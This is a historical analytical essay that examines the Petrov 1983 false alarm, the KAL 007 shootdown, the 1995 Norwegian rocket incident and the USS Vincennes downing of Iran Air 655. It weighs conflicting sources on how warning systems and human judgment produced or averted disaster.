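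The radars became prominent in the 2015 interview, which reports that Petrov decided partly because ground radar could not confirm a launch. He trusted the radars more than the satellites, but they could detect a missile only after it rose above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that radars gave the Soviet leadership up to 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. Even in a real attack, the radars would therefore have detected nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes. Petrov decided within the first five, when the lack of a radar detection was not yet evidence that the warning was false. It became strong evidence later, while he was waiting, and he may have combined the two stages in hindsight.

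The missing visual confirmation has a similar problem. The satellites also carried small telescopes that gave operators a wide view of the Earth, and Korducki lists the lack of telescope confirmation among Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning. But if the weather prevented the check, as Chatham House reports, operators would have seen no missiles whether or not any had been launched.

When Petrov phoned in his report, he was relying on the number of missiles, his knowledge of the system and perhaps the strange reliability figure. "50/50" may have been a fair estimate, but he reported with more certainty than that and gave his superiors no sign of how much doubt he had.

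Petrov apparently based his report on how reliable he thought the warning was, rather than on the consequences of a mistake. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he would start a third world war, and that he "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was". The consequences were also a good reason to report a false alarm, as he did. If he had been wrong, the radars would have detected the missiles some minutes later, leaving some time to decide on a response. If he had wrongly confirmed an attack, his superiors might have started preparing to retaliate.

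### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Many people believe that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, argued in a radio interview quoted by WGBH that Petrov's training required him to report the attack, and that doing so would have led to "the great nuclear war of 1983". Petrov told the BBC that any of his colleagues, had they been on duty, would have reported the alarm as a real attack.

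In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the agency's main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he led the country. After two years of looking for signs of a surprise attack, he might have believed a satellite warning that one had begun.

Two specialists on the Soviet system say that satellite data alone would not have been enough for a launch, but they disagree about what else was needed. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. Any of the command centers above Petrov could have recognized the alarm as false. If none had, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. Podvig says the launch itself would have had to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian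 major general, told the Associated Press that it would have required confirmation by radar.

Their case rests on a difference between Soviet and American planning. Lewis's conclusion depends on the Soviet Union having been prepared to launch on warning, but Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. During the 1980s they were adding the ability to fire after the first warheads had exploded, while others were still arriving. Chatham House calls this "launch under attack", a term the Pentagon uses differently.

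The purpose of Oko also supports the skeptics. According to Podvig, the military required the system to detect attacks large enough to threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, but never isolated launches. Five missiles were far too few to do that, so Petrov's superiors had much the same reason to doubt the warning as he did.

The skeptics have not shown that a launch was impossible. Podvig describes procedures, which frightened leaders can depart from, and in 2000 he and his coauthors still wrote that the arrangements for authorizing a launch in 1983 were unclear. Dvorkin, as a retired general, had some reason to be reassuring. But the skeptics explain step by step what would have happened after a confirmed warning, while Lewis goes directly from Petrov's report to a nuclear war. A launch on the night of 26 September was therefore unlikely whatever Petrov said.

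The preliminary command is a more plausible danger. In one of the worst years of the Cold War, it would have made Soviet nuclear forces ready to fire, probably for a few minutes until the radars failed to find any missiles. This need not have led to war, since American bomber crews had started their engines on false data in June 1980 without further harm. But Petrov, who could not know how much his answer would matter, made it less likely. Podvig gives him credit for this. The system's designers were proud that computers made the assessment, and it took "courage and guts" for a lieutenant colonel to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong.

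### What happened to Petrov

Petrov's superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly, according to Sweeney. They eventually reprimanded him for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat, because it was easier to blame a person than to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. In a 2004 interview with *Moscow News*, quoted by Chatham House, he said that if he had received a decoration "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the scientists who had built the system. The investigation found many other faults in Oko.

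Petrov's career suffered less than the popular story suggests. The Sun Journal reports that he was not promoted again, but he denied that his commanders had persecuted him, and he continued to work shifts in the bunker. He left the military in 1984 for a technical job on satellites and retired in 1993 to care for his ill wife. When she died, he had to borrow money for the funeral, and he worked as a security guard to repay it.

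The Soviet Union kept the incident secret. General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded Petrov, revealed it in the 1990s, although he had not supported Petrov at the time. Petrov later received several international awards. When a Time reporter called him a hero in 2015, he replied, "Nonsense! I was just doing my job." He died in May 2017, but the press did not report his death until about four months later.

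### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983, 25 days before Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Air Defense Forces, in which he served, shot down a South Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. The Boeing 747 was flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage. A navigation error took it far off course, toward the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East.

An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane was nearby, waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. Like the 747, it had four engines under its wings. According to Chatham House, the two aircraft crossed on Soviet radar, and the operators lost the RC-135 and began to follow the airliner. The RC-135 went home, while the controllers tracked what looked like a spy plane heading straight for Kamchatka. The airliner crossed the peninsula before Soviet fighters could stop it, then flew on toward Sakhalin, the next Soviet territory on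 its path.

Gennadi Osipovich, the pilot of a Su-15 fighter, came close enough to see Korean Airlines Flight 007. He reported flashing lights, but the controllers on the ground did not reconsider. They had tried to identify the aircraft by the number of its engines, in poor weather. In a 1996 interview with the *New York Times*, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, Osipovich said he had also seen two rows of windows: "I knew this was a civilian plane. But for me that meant nothing." He reasoned that a civilian aircraft was easy to convert for military use.

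Osipovich gave a different account in another interview, saying he wondered what the aircraft was only after firing and that it resembled a large Soviet transport plane. He also said his superiors had told him to falsify his story. If the 1996 version is true, he identified the type of aircraft correctly but was wrong about its purpose. The lights and windows were good evidence that it was an airliner, but they did not convince him that the flight was civilian because he had assumed that a spy plane might look like an airliner.

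His commanders made a similar assumption from the flight path. In ground recordings that Russia later released, one general suggested that the plane might be civilian. Anatoly Kornukov, who commanded the fighter's base, dismissed the idea because the aircraft had flown over Kamchatka and come in from the ocean without identifying itself, which a lost airliner would also have done.

Soviet forces had followed the aircraft for two and a half hours, but they now had only minutes to act before it crossed the narrow southern part of Sakhalin and was over international waters again. It had already escaped once that night, although standing orders required the air defenses to stop intruders. Osipovich fired cannon bursts as a warning, but his fighter carried no tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew probably saw nothing. At 3:26 a.m. Tokyo time he fired two missiles and reported, "The target is destroyed."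 The damaged airliner stayed in the air for at least 12 more minutes before crashing into the sea west of Sakhalin, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*.

President Reagan called the shootdown a massacre. An American diplomat interviewed in ADST's *The Downing of KAL Flight 007* (2014) thought Reagan had exaggerated Soviet guilt. He recalled that an American intelligence chief in Seoul had agreed with him that the radio exchange between the pilot and the controllers showed a tragic accident rather than deliberate mass murder. Osipovich's 1996 account fits neither description very well. He did not set out to kill passengers, but he saw that the aircraft was an airliner and fired without finding out whether it carried any.

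International tension alone cannot explain why Petrov doubted and rejected the satellite warning when the officers involved in the shootdown had no such doubts. Both cases happened in the same month, under the same fear of American attack, and the shootdown had made relations even worse by the time of Petrov's alarm. Tension may still make operators more likely to believe false alarms. Chatham House argues that it made the satellite warning more believable, and two cases are not enough to show that it had no effect.

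Military culture explains the shootdown better than it explains Petrov's decision. In April 1978 Soviet air defenses had fired on another lost Korean airliner, near Murmansk, and killed two of the 109 people on board. The two incidents suggest a settled way of dealing with intruders. Petrov belonged to the same service, but he was an engineer in a technical post. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who knew him, believed that nobody had trained him to treat a computer's assessment as final. If so, Petrov was an exception to the culture around him, as he himself thought. If Podvig is right that the higher command centers would also have doubted the alarm, the culture of the warning system was more cautious than Petrov believed.

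The two situations also differed in ways that had little to do with anyone's character. American reconnaissance planes regularly flew near Kamchatka, and one had been there that same night, so a spy plane was a reasonable first guess. A nuclear missile attack was a less plausible one, because no country had ever launched one. If Petrov wrongly dismissed an attack, the radars could still detect the missiles. But if Osipovich's commanders waited, they would lose the intruder for the second time that night and have to explain why. Waiting would have been safe for everyone on the aircraft, because if nobody had acted, the lost airliner would have left Soviet airspace.

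## The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

The object that alarmed Russian radar operators on 25 January 1995 was real, unlike the missiles Petrov's satellites had reported. It was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Andøya, an island off northwestern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was 21 meters long and weighed about six tons, according to Higgins's newspaper report the following week, *How Boris saved the Kremlin*. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometers and fell into the sea near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen 23 minutes after launch. The early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula, detected it correctly, but the operators then had to find out what it was and where it was going.

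### Why one rocket looked like an attack

Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, but none as big as this one. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a Trident, an American nuclear missile launched from submarines, and concluded that the radar could not have distinguished the two. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. The third stage burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage appeared at about the height and speed of a Trident burning its second stage. The rocket also shed its nose cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident.

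A single Trident could blind the radars before a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion at high altitude leaves electrically charged air that blocks or distorts radar signals. It could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces by itself, and Petrov had doubted a warning of five missiles for much the same reason. According to Forden and colleagues, the rocket's path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take from their main silo fields to Moscow. Several warheads exploding there could have hidden the missiles behind them.

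Russian officers also had reason to fear a direct hit. Much of the evidence about their response comes from a *Washington Post* article by David Hoffman, which Roberts (1998) entered into the Congressional Record in a US Senate speech, *NATO Expansion*. Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometers on a different path, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about half that far from Andøya. The Kola peninsula, where Russia bases nuclear-armed submarines, was five or six minutes' flight away.

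### The notice that did not reach the radar crews

Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier, in a Foreign Ministry letter of 21 December 1994 to the embassies in Oslo. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), a website run by Pavel Podvig, published the letter. It listed one four-stage Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets, to be launched between 5 a.m. and noon on days from 15 January to 10 February. The letter did not name a day because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions. It gave the area where each stage should fall, the last in the Arctic Ocean, so a reader with a map could have seen that the rocket would fly away from Russia.

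Accounts differ on what went wrong. Roberts told the Senate that the letter got lost in the mail. According to Chatham House, others blame the Russian Foreign Ministry for not passing it to the military. Podvig suggested in 2005 that officials might have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket was much larger than the earlier ones. The letter was mainly a warning to ships and did not give the rocket's size or peak altitude. If Podvig is right, delivering the letter to the radar crews might not have been enough to prevent the alarm.

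Higgins reports that Norway also issued a notice to airmen and, on the day, broadcast the launch time and place on radio frequencies used by ships. A Russian scientist was even visiting the range that day. But there was no arrangement for sending such notices directly to Russia's warning system. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covered ballistic missile launches but not research rockets, and Norway was not a party to it. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident.

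### What the nuclear briefcase does

Hoffman's account of how the alarm moved upward relies on Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of Russia's nuclear briefcase. Devyanin said the radar operators risked a reprimand for a false alarm but also remembered Mathias Rust, a German teenager who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty passed the report on rather than risk being blamed for a disaster. Unlike Petrov, who had given his superiors a firmer answer than his own doubts justified, these officers passed their uncertainty up the chain.

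According to Devyanin, the general then sent the alert through Kavkaz, a secure communications network, to three briefcases called Cheget, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. The briefcases alert these leaders, connect them in a conference call and let them follow a missile's track. If the leaders agree to act, they can also use the briefcases to send the preliminary command required before any launch order.

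The briefcase does not fire missiles, and Hoffman reports that the General Staff controls the launch codes and the launch process. Smithsonian magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* instead describes the briefcase as holding the codes. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces quoted by Chatham House, called the popular idea of a "nuclear button" erroneous because no missile can be launched without the crews at the General Staff's command posts. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that no account of the 1995 incident describes Yeltsin sending even the preliminary command. If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, he did so to join an emergency call, much as an American president would join a missile attack conference.

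### From detection to stand-down

Russia has never published an official record of the alert. The dates of the rocket's flight and the public statements are firm, but nearly all the times given for events inside the Russian command are estimates or are repeated from other reports.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 06:24 Greenwich time | The rocket lifts off. | Documented in the press within days |
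| Soon afterwards | The radar detects it and operators report it. | Sokolov confirmed the report, but no exact time is public. |
| "Within minutes" | The alert reaches Yeltsin's briefcase. | Devyanin's account and Yeltsin's statement; disputed |
| After about 10 minutes of tracking | Russian leaders end the alert. | Forden and colleagues repeat this without naming a source. |
| 23 minutes after launch | The rocket falls into the sea. | Documented; Smithsonian magazine gives 24 minutes. |
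| That afternoon | The news agency Interfax reports that Russian defenses shot down a rocket, then withdraws the story within about an hour. | Documented |
| 26 January | Yeltsin says he used the briefcase the day before. | Documented |

The ten-minute figure is at least consistent with the flight. Forden and colleagues write that the leaders watched the rocket until it was near its highest point, which would be about 12 minutes after launch on a 23-minute flight. Hoffman's article gives eight minutes as the time a Russian president would have to decide whether to launch before enemy missiles arrived, though other accounts use that figure for the length of the alert. A Russian newspaper quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) said the whole crisis lasted around half an hour.

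Reports also conflict on how far the alert spread. Smithsonian magazine says, without citing a source, that submarine commanders got orders to prepare for a nuclear response. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert, told Hoffman that a signal to increase readiness went out to Russia's nuclear forces. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews at missile bases. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there was "some sort of" alert but not a full one. Blair, Sokov and Woolsey could all be right if the signal reached higher command posts but not the launch crews.

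### How close was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age." In a passage from his 1999 book quoted by Russia Matters, he argued that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat, able to decide on a launch immediately. Wright (2015) went further in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, writing that the rocket led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States.

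Pry's argument depends heavily on what Yeltsin said the next day. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* quotes him as saying that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time, had linked up instantly with his generals and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". But he also said, in a remark that alarmed accounts tend to omit, that "we knew in a minute" where the rocket had come from and where it would land. If both statements were true, the armed forces already knew when he joined the call that the rocket would fall harmlessly into the sea.

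Yeltsin also had a motive to exaggerate. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he told reporters that the rocket had perhaps been a test, prompted by constant media talk of Russian weakness. He praised the forces for spotting a rocket that was "not so big", although it was the largest Norway had ever launched. Some Western military observers told Higgins that Yeltsin might have invented the briefcase story. According to a 1997 report in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, the warning forces had their own reason to play up the incident, because they were resisting a plan to put them under the command of the missile forces.

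Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase on 25 January. He writes that no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and that some evidence suggests that officers demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. That evidence is also thin, since his cited source is a message Blair sent him in 2014. Podvig previously held a different view. In 2000 he and his coauthors wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved, and in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a memo for the tenth anniversary, he still thought that the alarm seemed to have reached the highest level.

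Podvig's stronger argument, which does not depend on whether the briefcase was open, is that the warning system distinguished a single target from a group or a massive launch. He told Russia Matters that nothing in the Russian system was designed to launch missiles in response to a single target. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10 and said the Cold War had produced far more serious incidents. His 2025 paper describes one from January 1978, when the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program to impress a visiting official without telling his superiors. The program simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including that of the General Staff. Officers canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

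Sokov accepts the briefcase story but rejects Pry's conclusion. In PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, he uses the incident to argue against the suspicion that Russia had a "dead hand", a system that would launch missiles automatically after a warning. By his account, the alarm activated Yeltsin's briefcase, but people assessed the situation within minutes and lowered the alert.

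Blair and Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who also studied the warning system, made a more modest case for concern. Blair told Hoffman that what mattered was the confusion during the minutes when Yeltsin would have had to make a real decision. Postol pointed out that the incident happened in a calm period and that events could go worse in a crisis. Podvig's account of the procedures reduces this concern but does not remove it. Still, the concern is about a future alarm and does not make 1995 the most dangerous moment of the missile age. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines because of false data, and nobody has documented a comparable step by Russian forces in 1995.

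### What ended the alert

Popular accounts often credit Yeltsin with preventing a war. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control advocate quoted by Russia Matters, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him that he had to launch, and that he concluded "his radars were in error". Cirincione named no source for the advice, and the radars had correctly detected a rocket. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says more cautiously that Yeltsin "allegedly doubted" the threat. Yeltsin would have gained from saying that his good sense had prevented a war, but he boasted instead about how well his forces had tracked the rocket.

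The political calm probably helped. Russia and the United States had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming their missiles at each other, so an attack was very unlikely to begin with and any warning of one was less believable. But the duty officers still passed the alarm upward, and they could not infer from the political situation where this rocket would land.

Officers at the radar warning station told *Izvestia* in 1997 that they had quickly seen that the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and that they needed to do nothing out of the ordinary. According to Hoffman, the rocket's last motor burned out 93 seconds after launch. From then on, a computer could project its path to the point of impact. Anyone who took it for a Trident had to allow for another burn, because a Trident would still have had its third stage to fire at that point. Another burn became less likely the longer the rocket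 coasted.

The rocket's northward path ruled out a strike on Moscow or the Kola bases, but not an explosion meant to blind the radars. To rule that out, the Russians needed other evidence. Their satellites watched the American silo fields around the clock. No record of Yeltsin's display is public, but Forden infers from what the satellites could detect, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, that it must have shown no mass launch for such an explosion to conceal. The satellites could not cover the oceans where Trident submarines patrolled, and Forden and colleagues think this gap may explain why the leaders kept watching until the rocket was near its peak. By then it had not exploded and no other missiles had appeared.

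The tracking data and the satellites therefore explain the outcome better than anyone's intuition does. Petrov had to judge his warning before any radar could help him, but in 1995 the officers could learn most of what they needed by watching for a few more minutes. Waiting could have been dangerous, because a missile aimed at the Kola submarine bases would have landed before the reported ten minutes were over. If Podvig is right about the procedures, Russian leaders could accept that risk because they planned to retaliate after the first explosions, with whatever forces survived.

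## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas in southern Iran on its way to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes thought he was facing an Iranian F-14 fighter. Unlike the Russian officers in 1995, he believed he did not have time to keep watching, because the aircraft would soon be close enough to attack his ship.

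US Central Command appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the crew's testimony with the tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system. The tapes show an airliner climbing normally, but several crew members remembered a fighter descending toward them.

### What the crew had reason to expect

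Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked an American frigate, USS Stark. The Stark's crew failed to respond, and 37 sailors died. American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before they fired. Fogarty lists the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

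A second precedent came eleven weeks earlier, on 18 April 1988, when Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during a battle between American and Iranian ships in the same waters. One fighter kept approaching the cruiser USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings, and the Wainwright damaged it with a missile.

On 25 June, Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, and the Vincennes received a warning about it the next day. The F-14 was built to fight other aircraft, and there was no record of an Iranian F-14 bombing a ship. But Iran was adapting other aircraft to attack ships, and analysts thought it might have adapted its F-14s too, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's history director. Intelligence reports also predicted an attack around the American 4 July holiday.

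A standing order for American ships in the Gulf called a suicide attack the most serious threat and said the attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. A crew that took this literally could never rule out an attack just because an approaching aircraft was behaving like an airliner.

On an ordinary day, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from the airport in the previous week, while the civil timetable for that Sunday listed ten flights under six flight numbers. An F-14 was more likely than usual that morning because the Vincennes was in a battle and because, on three of the previous four days, the patrol had started within about 15 minutes of the time of day when Flight 655 took off.

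Gunboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had fired toward the ship's helicopter, and Rogers had taken the Vincennes north at high speed. The ship opened fire on the boats at 9:43 by its own clock. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from a joint civil-military airport. At 9:50 a shell jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center.

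### Seven minutes in two records

In that room, an identification supervisor checked aircraft transponders and a tactical information coordinator reported on air tracks over an internal voice circuit. A senior officer sitting beside Rogers advised him on air warfare. According to Nancy Roberts's *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Naval Postgraduate School, 1992), the ship did not record its internal conversations, so the crew's words below come partly from radio recordings and partly from memory. Distances are in nautical miles.

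| Ship's time | What Aegis recorded | What people said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | An aircraft over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet, sending civil code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". Several people later remember hearing that fighters had taken off. |
| 9:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor looks at the airline timetable and does not find the flight. |
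| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, civil code only | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. The adviser tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching. |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, about 350 knots | The adviser says the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers holds his fire. One operator later recalls saying that the aircraft was descending. |
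| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | The information coordinator reports the height correctly until about 15 miles, then says it is falling. |
| 9:54:05 | Between 12 and 10 miles, above 12,000 feet, about 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key. |
| 9:54:43 | The first missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Later that day the ship reports an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. |

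Aegis issued no false attack warning. It could automatically alert the crew to certain approaching aircraft, but the tapes show that no track triggered an alert during the engagement. A person first labeled the aircraft hostile, following an instruction to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. People also labeled it an F-14. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

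The displays made a mistake easier, however. Rogers and his adviser sat before large screens that showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its height. To find the height, someone had to select the track and read a number from a small text panel. The number did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the reader had to remember the previous number and compare the two. Rogers kept his screen on the gunboats and relied on others to tell him about aircraft.

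The radio warnings to the aircraft also gave its correct altitude. In successive warnings, two operators said the aircraft was at 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, so anyone who listened to the warnings in order could have worked out that it was climbing.

### Where the military code came from

Military and civilian aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent code 6760 in Mode III throughout its flight. The identification supervisor reported code 1100 in Mode II, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could answer in Mode II, so a Mode II reply from this aircraft would have meant it was not an Airbus.

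Fogarty's investigators traced the error to a control box that worked separately from the ship's main displays. It showed transponder replies from an area called the gate, set by range and direction. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left the runway, which placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he did not move it by hand for almost 90 seconds, so the box went on collecting replies from the airport while the airliner flew toward the ship.

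A transponder on the ground so far away would normally be out of range, but that morning the air near the sea surface trapped radio waves and carried them well beyond the horizon, an effect called ducting. The probable source of the code was therefore a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty could not identify it but thought it might have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. Cox thinks it was most likely an F-14.

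The main Aegis computer matched each transponder reply to a track before displaying it, and it never recorded a military code for Flight 655. The crew believed a conflicting reading of the same transponder, obtained by a less reliable method.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not consider this a critical error. In his endorsement of the report, he argued that without the code Rogers would still have had to treat the aircraft as an assumed enemy. Crowe was right about the formal rules, but the crew had a reason to keep looking while the aircraft was only an assumed enemy, because that label meant nobody knew what it was, whereas the label based on the code implied that somebody had identified it.

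### How one label shaped later readings

Several people believed that the ship's intelligence team had also reported F-14s taking off. The team denied it, and Fogarty could conclude only that the team had probably given the first alert. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, noted the denial and gave more weight to the code. The rumor and the code seemed to the crew to be two independent sources.

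The "F-14" label spread within about a minute. An operator attached it to the track on the large screen, the adviser reported it to headquarters in Bahrain, and the information coordinator reported it to the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. Headquarters agreed to the plan to fire, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. But headquarters had no working data link and could not check the identification, so its agreement was a second opinion only on whether the rules allowed the ship to fire.

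The information coordinator did query the transponder again and got only the civil code. He could explain this away, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes. Other evidence went the same way:

- The ship detected no fighter radar. An F-14 could fly with its radar switched off.
- The aircraft was three or four miles from the center of its airway, and Rogers thought airliners always kept to the center. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of the adviser showed it as a single line.
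- An Iranian patrol plane to the west had turned toward the ship, as if to guide an attacker. It had answered a radio challenge and promised to stay clear.

Each of these explanations was possible, but a civil code, no fighter radar and a position well inside an airway were all at least as likely for an airliner as for an F-14, so none of these observations was evidence for an F-14.

The F-14 label influenced the radio warnings. The operator on the military distress frequency first addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", then an "Iranian fighter" and finally an "Iranian F-14". His colleague on the civil frequency called the same aircraft "unidentified" or "unknown" throughout.

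One officer, standing behind Rogers, openly doubted the label. He saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing and jumped up to say it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, but nobody took the suggestion further.

### The reports of "descending"

According to Crowe, Rogers first heard that the aircraft was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. The report came from the information coordinator, whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing.

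The text panel listed range and height among other figures, and the range was falling. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out only the range, which listeners mistook for height, or might have confused the two numbers himself.

On the advice of a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, he also offered a psychological explanation called scenario fulfillment, in which people read ambiguous and contrary data as confirming the situation they already expect. Once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, the coordinator had apparently distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The coordinator also thought that the officer coordinating the ship's air defenses was weak, so he stepped in. He called out updates whenever the voice circuit was free so that nobody would forget the aircraft during the gun battle, and by the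 end he was reportedly yelling.

The medical advisers doubted this explanation, at least in the passage that Rogers published in his 1992 memoir and that Roberts quotes. They found it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, had misread their displays in the same way.

But the five people may not each have misread their own display. Crowe found three others who supported the coordinator, but he was not sure that they had reached their conclusion independently. They could all hear the same voice circuit, and one man who reported hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet was sitting at a console that did not show height. Mistaken memory probably added to the agreement. Several witnesses recalled a height of 7,800 feet, which Flight 655 passed through only about half a minute after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea.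 They may have seen that number after the shot and later remembered seeing it before.

This makes one mistake that others repeated more plausible than five separate mistakes, but it does not establish that expectation caused the first one. Fogarty wrote only that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role", and Roberts complains that later writers treated this speculation as a finding. In October 1988 five psychologists testified to Congress, relying on the report and its endorsements without examining the crew. They blamed "predictable failings in human judgment" under intense stress and with complex technology. Their testimony helped start a Navy research program on decisions under stress.

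### The reused track number

Another explanation is that some of the crew correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The Vincennes first gave Flight 655 the track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, gave it 4131. The two ships' computers shared their tracks over a radio network called Link 11, and at 9:48 the Vincennes's system matched both numbers to the same aircraft. It kept 4131 and dropped 4474, which could then be assigned to another track.

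At 9:51 a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the network and sent out the position of an American strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. This aircraft's number was 4474, which had earlier been the airliner's. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up 4474 would now have seen the strike aircraft's height and speed.

According to Roberts, Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (1992), argues that the second aircraft was an A-6 attack plane from the Forrestal and that the crew saw its descent on their screens. Cox presents this as established fact, writing that Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. A later paper from the same school, *The Vicennes incident*, calls this only one possible explanation.

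The reported speed is the best evidence that the crew mistook another aircraft's data for Flight 655's. The crew reported 445 knots, but Flight 655 never went much above 385. According to Fogarty's timeline, a fire-control operator called up track 4474, a different aircraft, for five seconds at about 9:52, when its speed was 448 knots. So at least one person on the ship looked at the wrong aircraft, and its speed nearly matched the speed the crew later reported for the supposed F-14.

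However, the system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after that look, by 9:53:44 at the latest, and according to Fogarty the reports to Rogers were correct until about 9:53:45. The information coordinator remembered reporting a falling height at 11, 10 and 9 miles, when track 4474 was no longer in the system. He also remembered that the number had changed while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. Confusion over the track numbers could explain the wrong speed and perhaps the earlier call of "descending" at 9:52, but it does not easily explain the coordinator's calls.

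Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over Link 11 because no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, but the shared number was 4474. The tapes cannot show whether there was a mix-up because they did not record which tracks Rogers and his adviser had selected.

### The unanswered warnings and the missed timetable

Fogarty counts five warnings from the Vincennes on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. Cox counts seven military and three civil. The military warnings had almost no chance of reaching an airliner. The Navy knew this, since the briefing for ships entering the Gulf said that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency.

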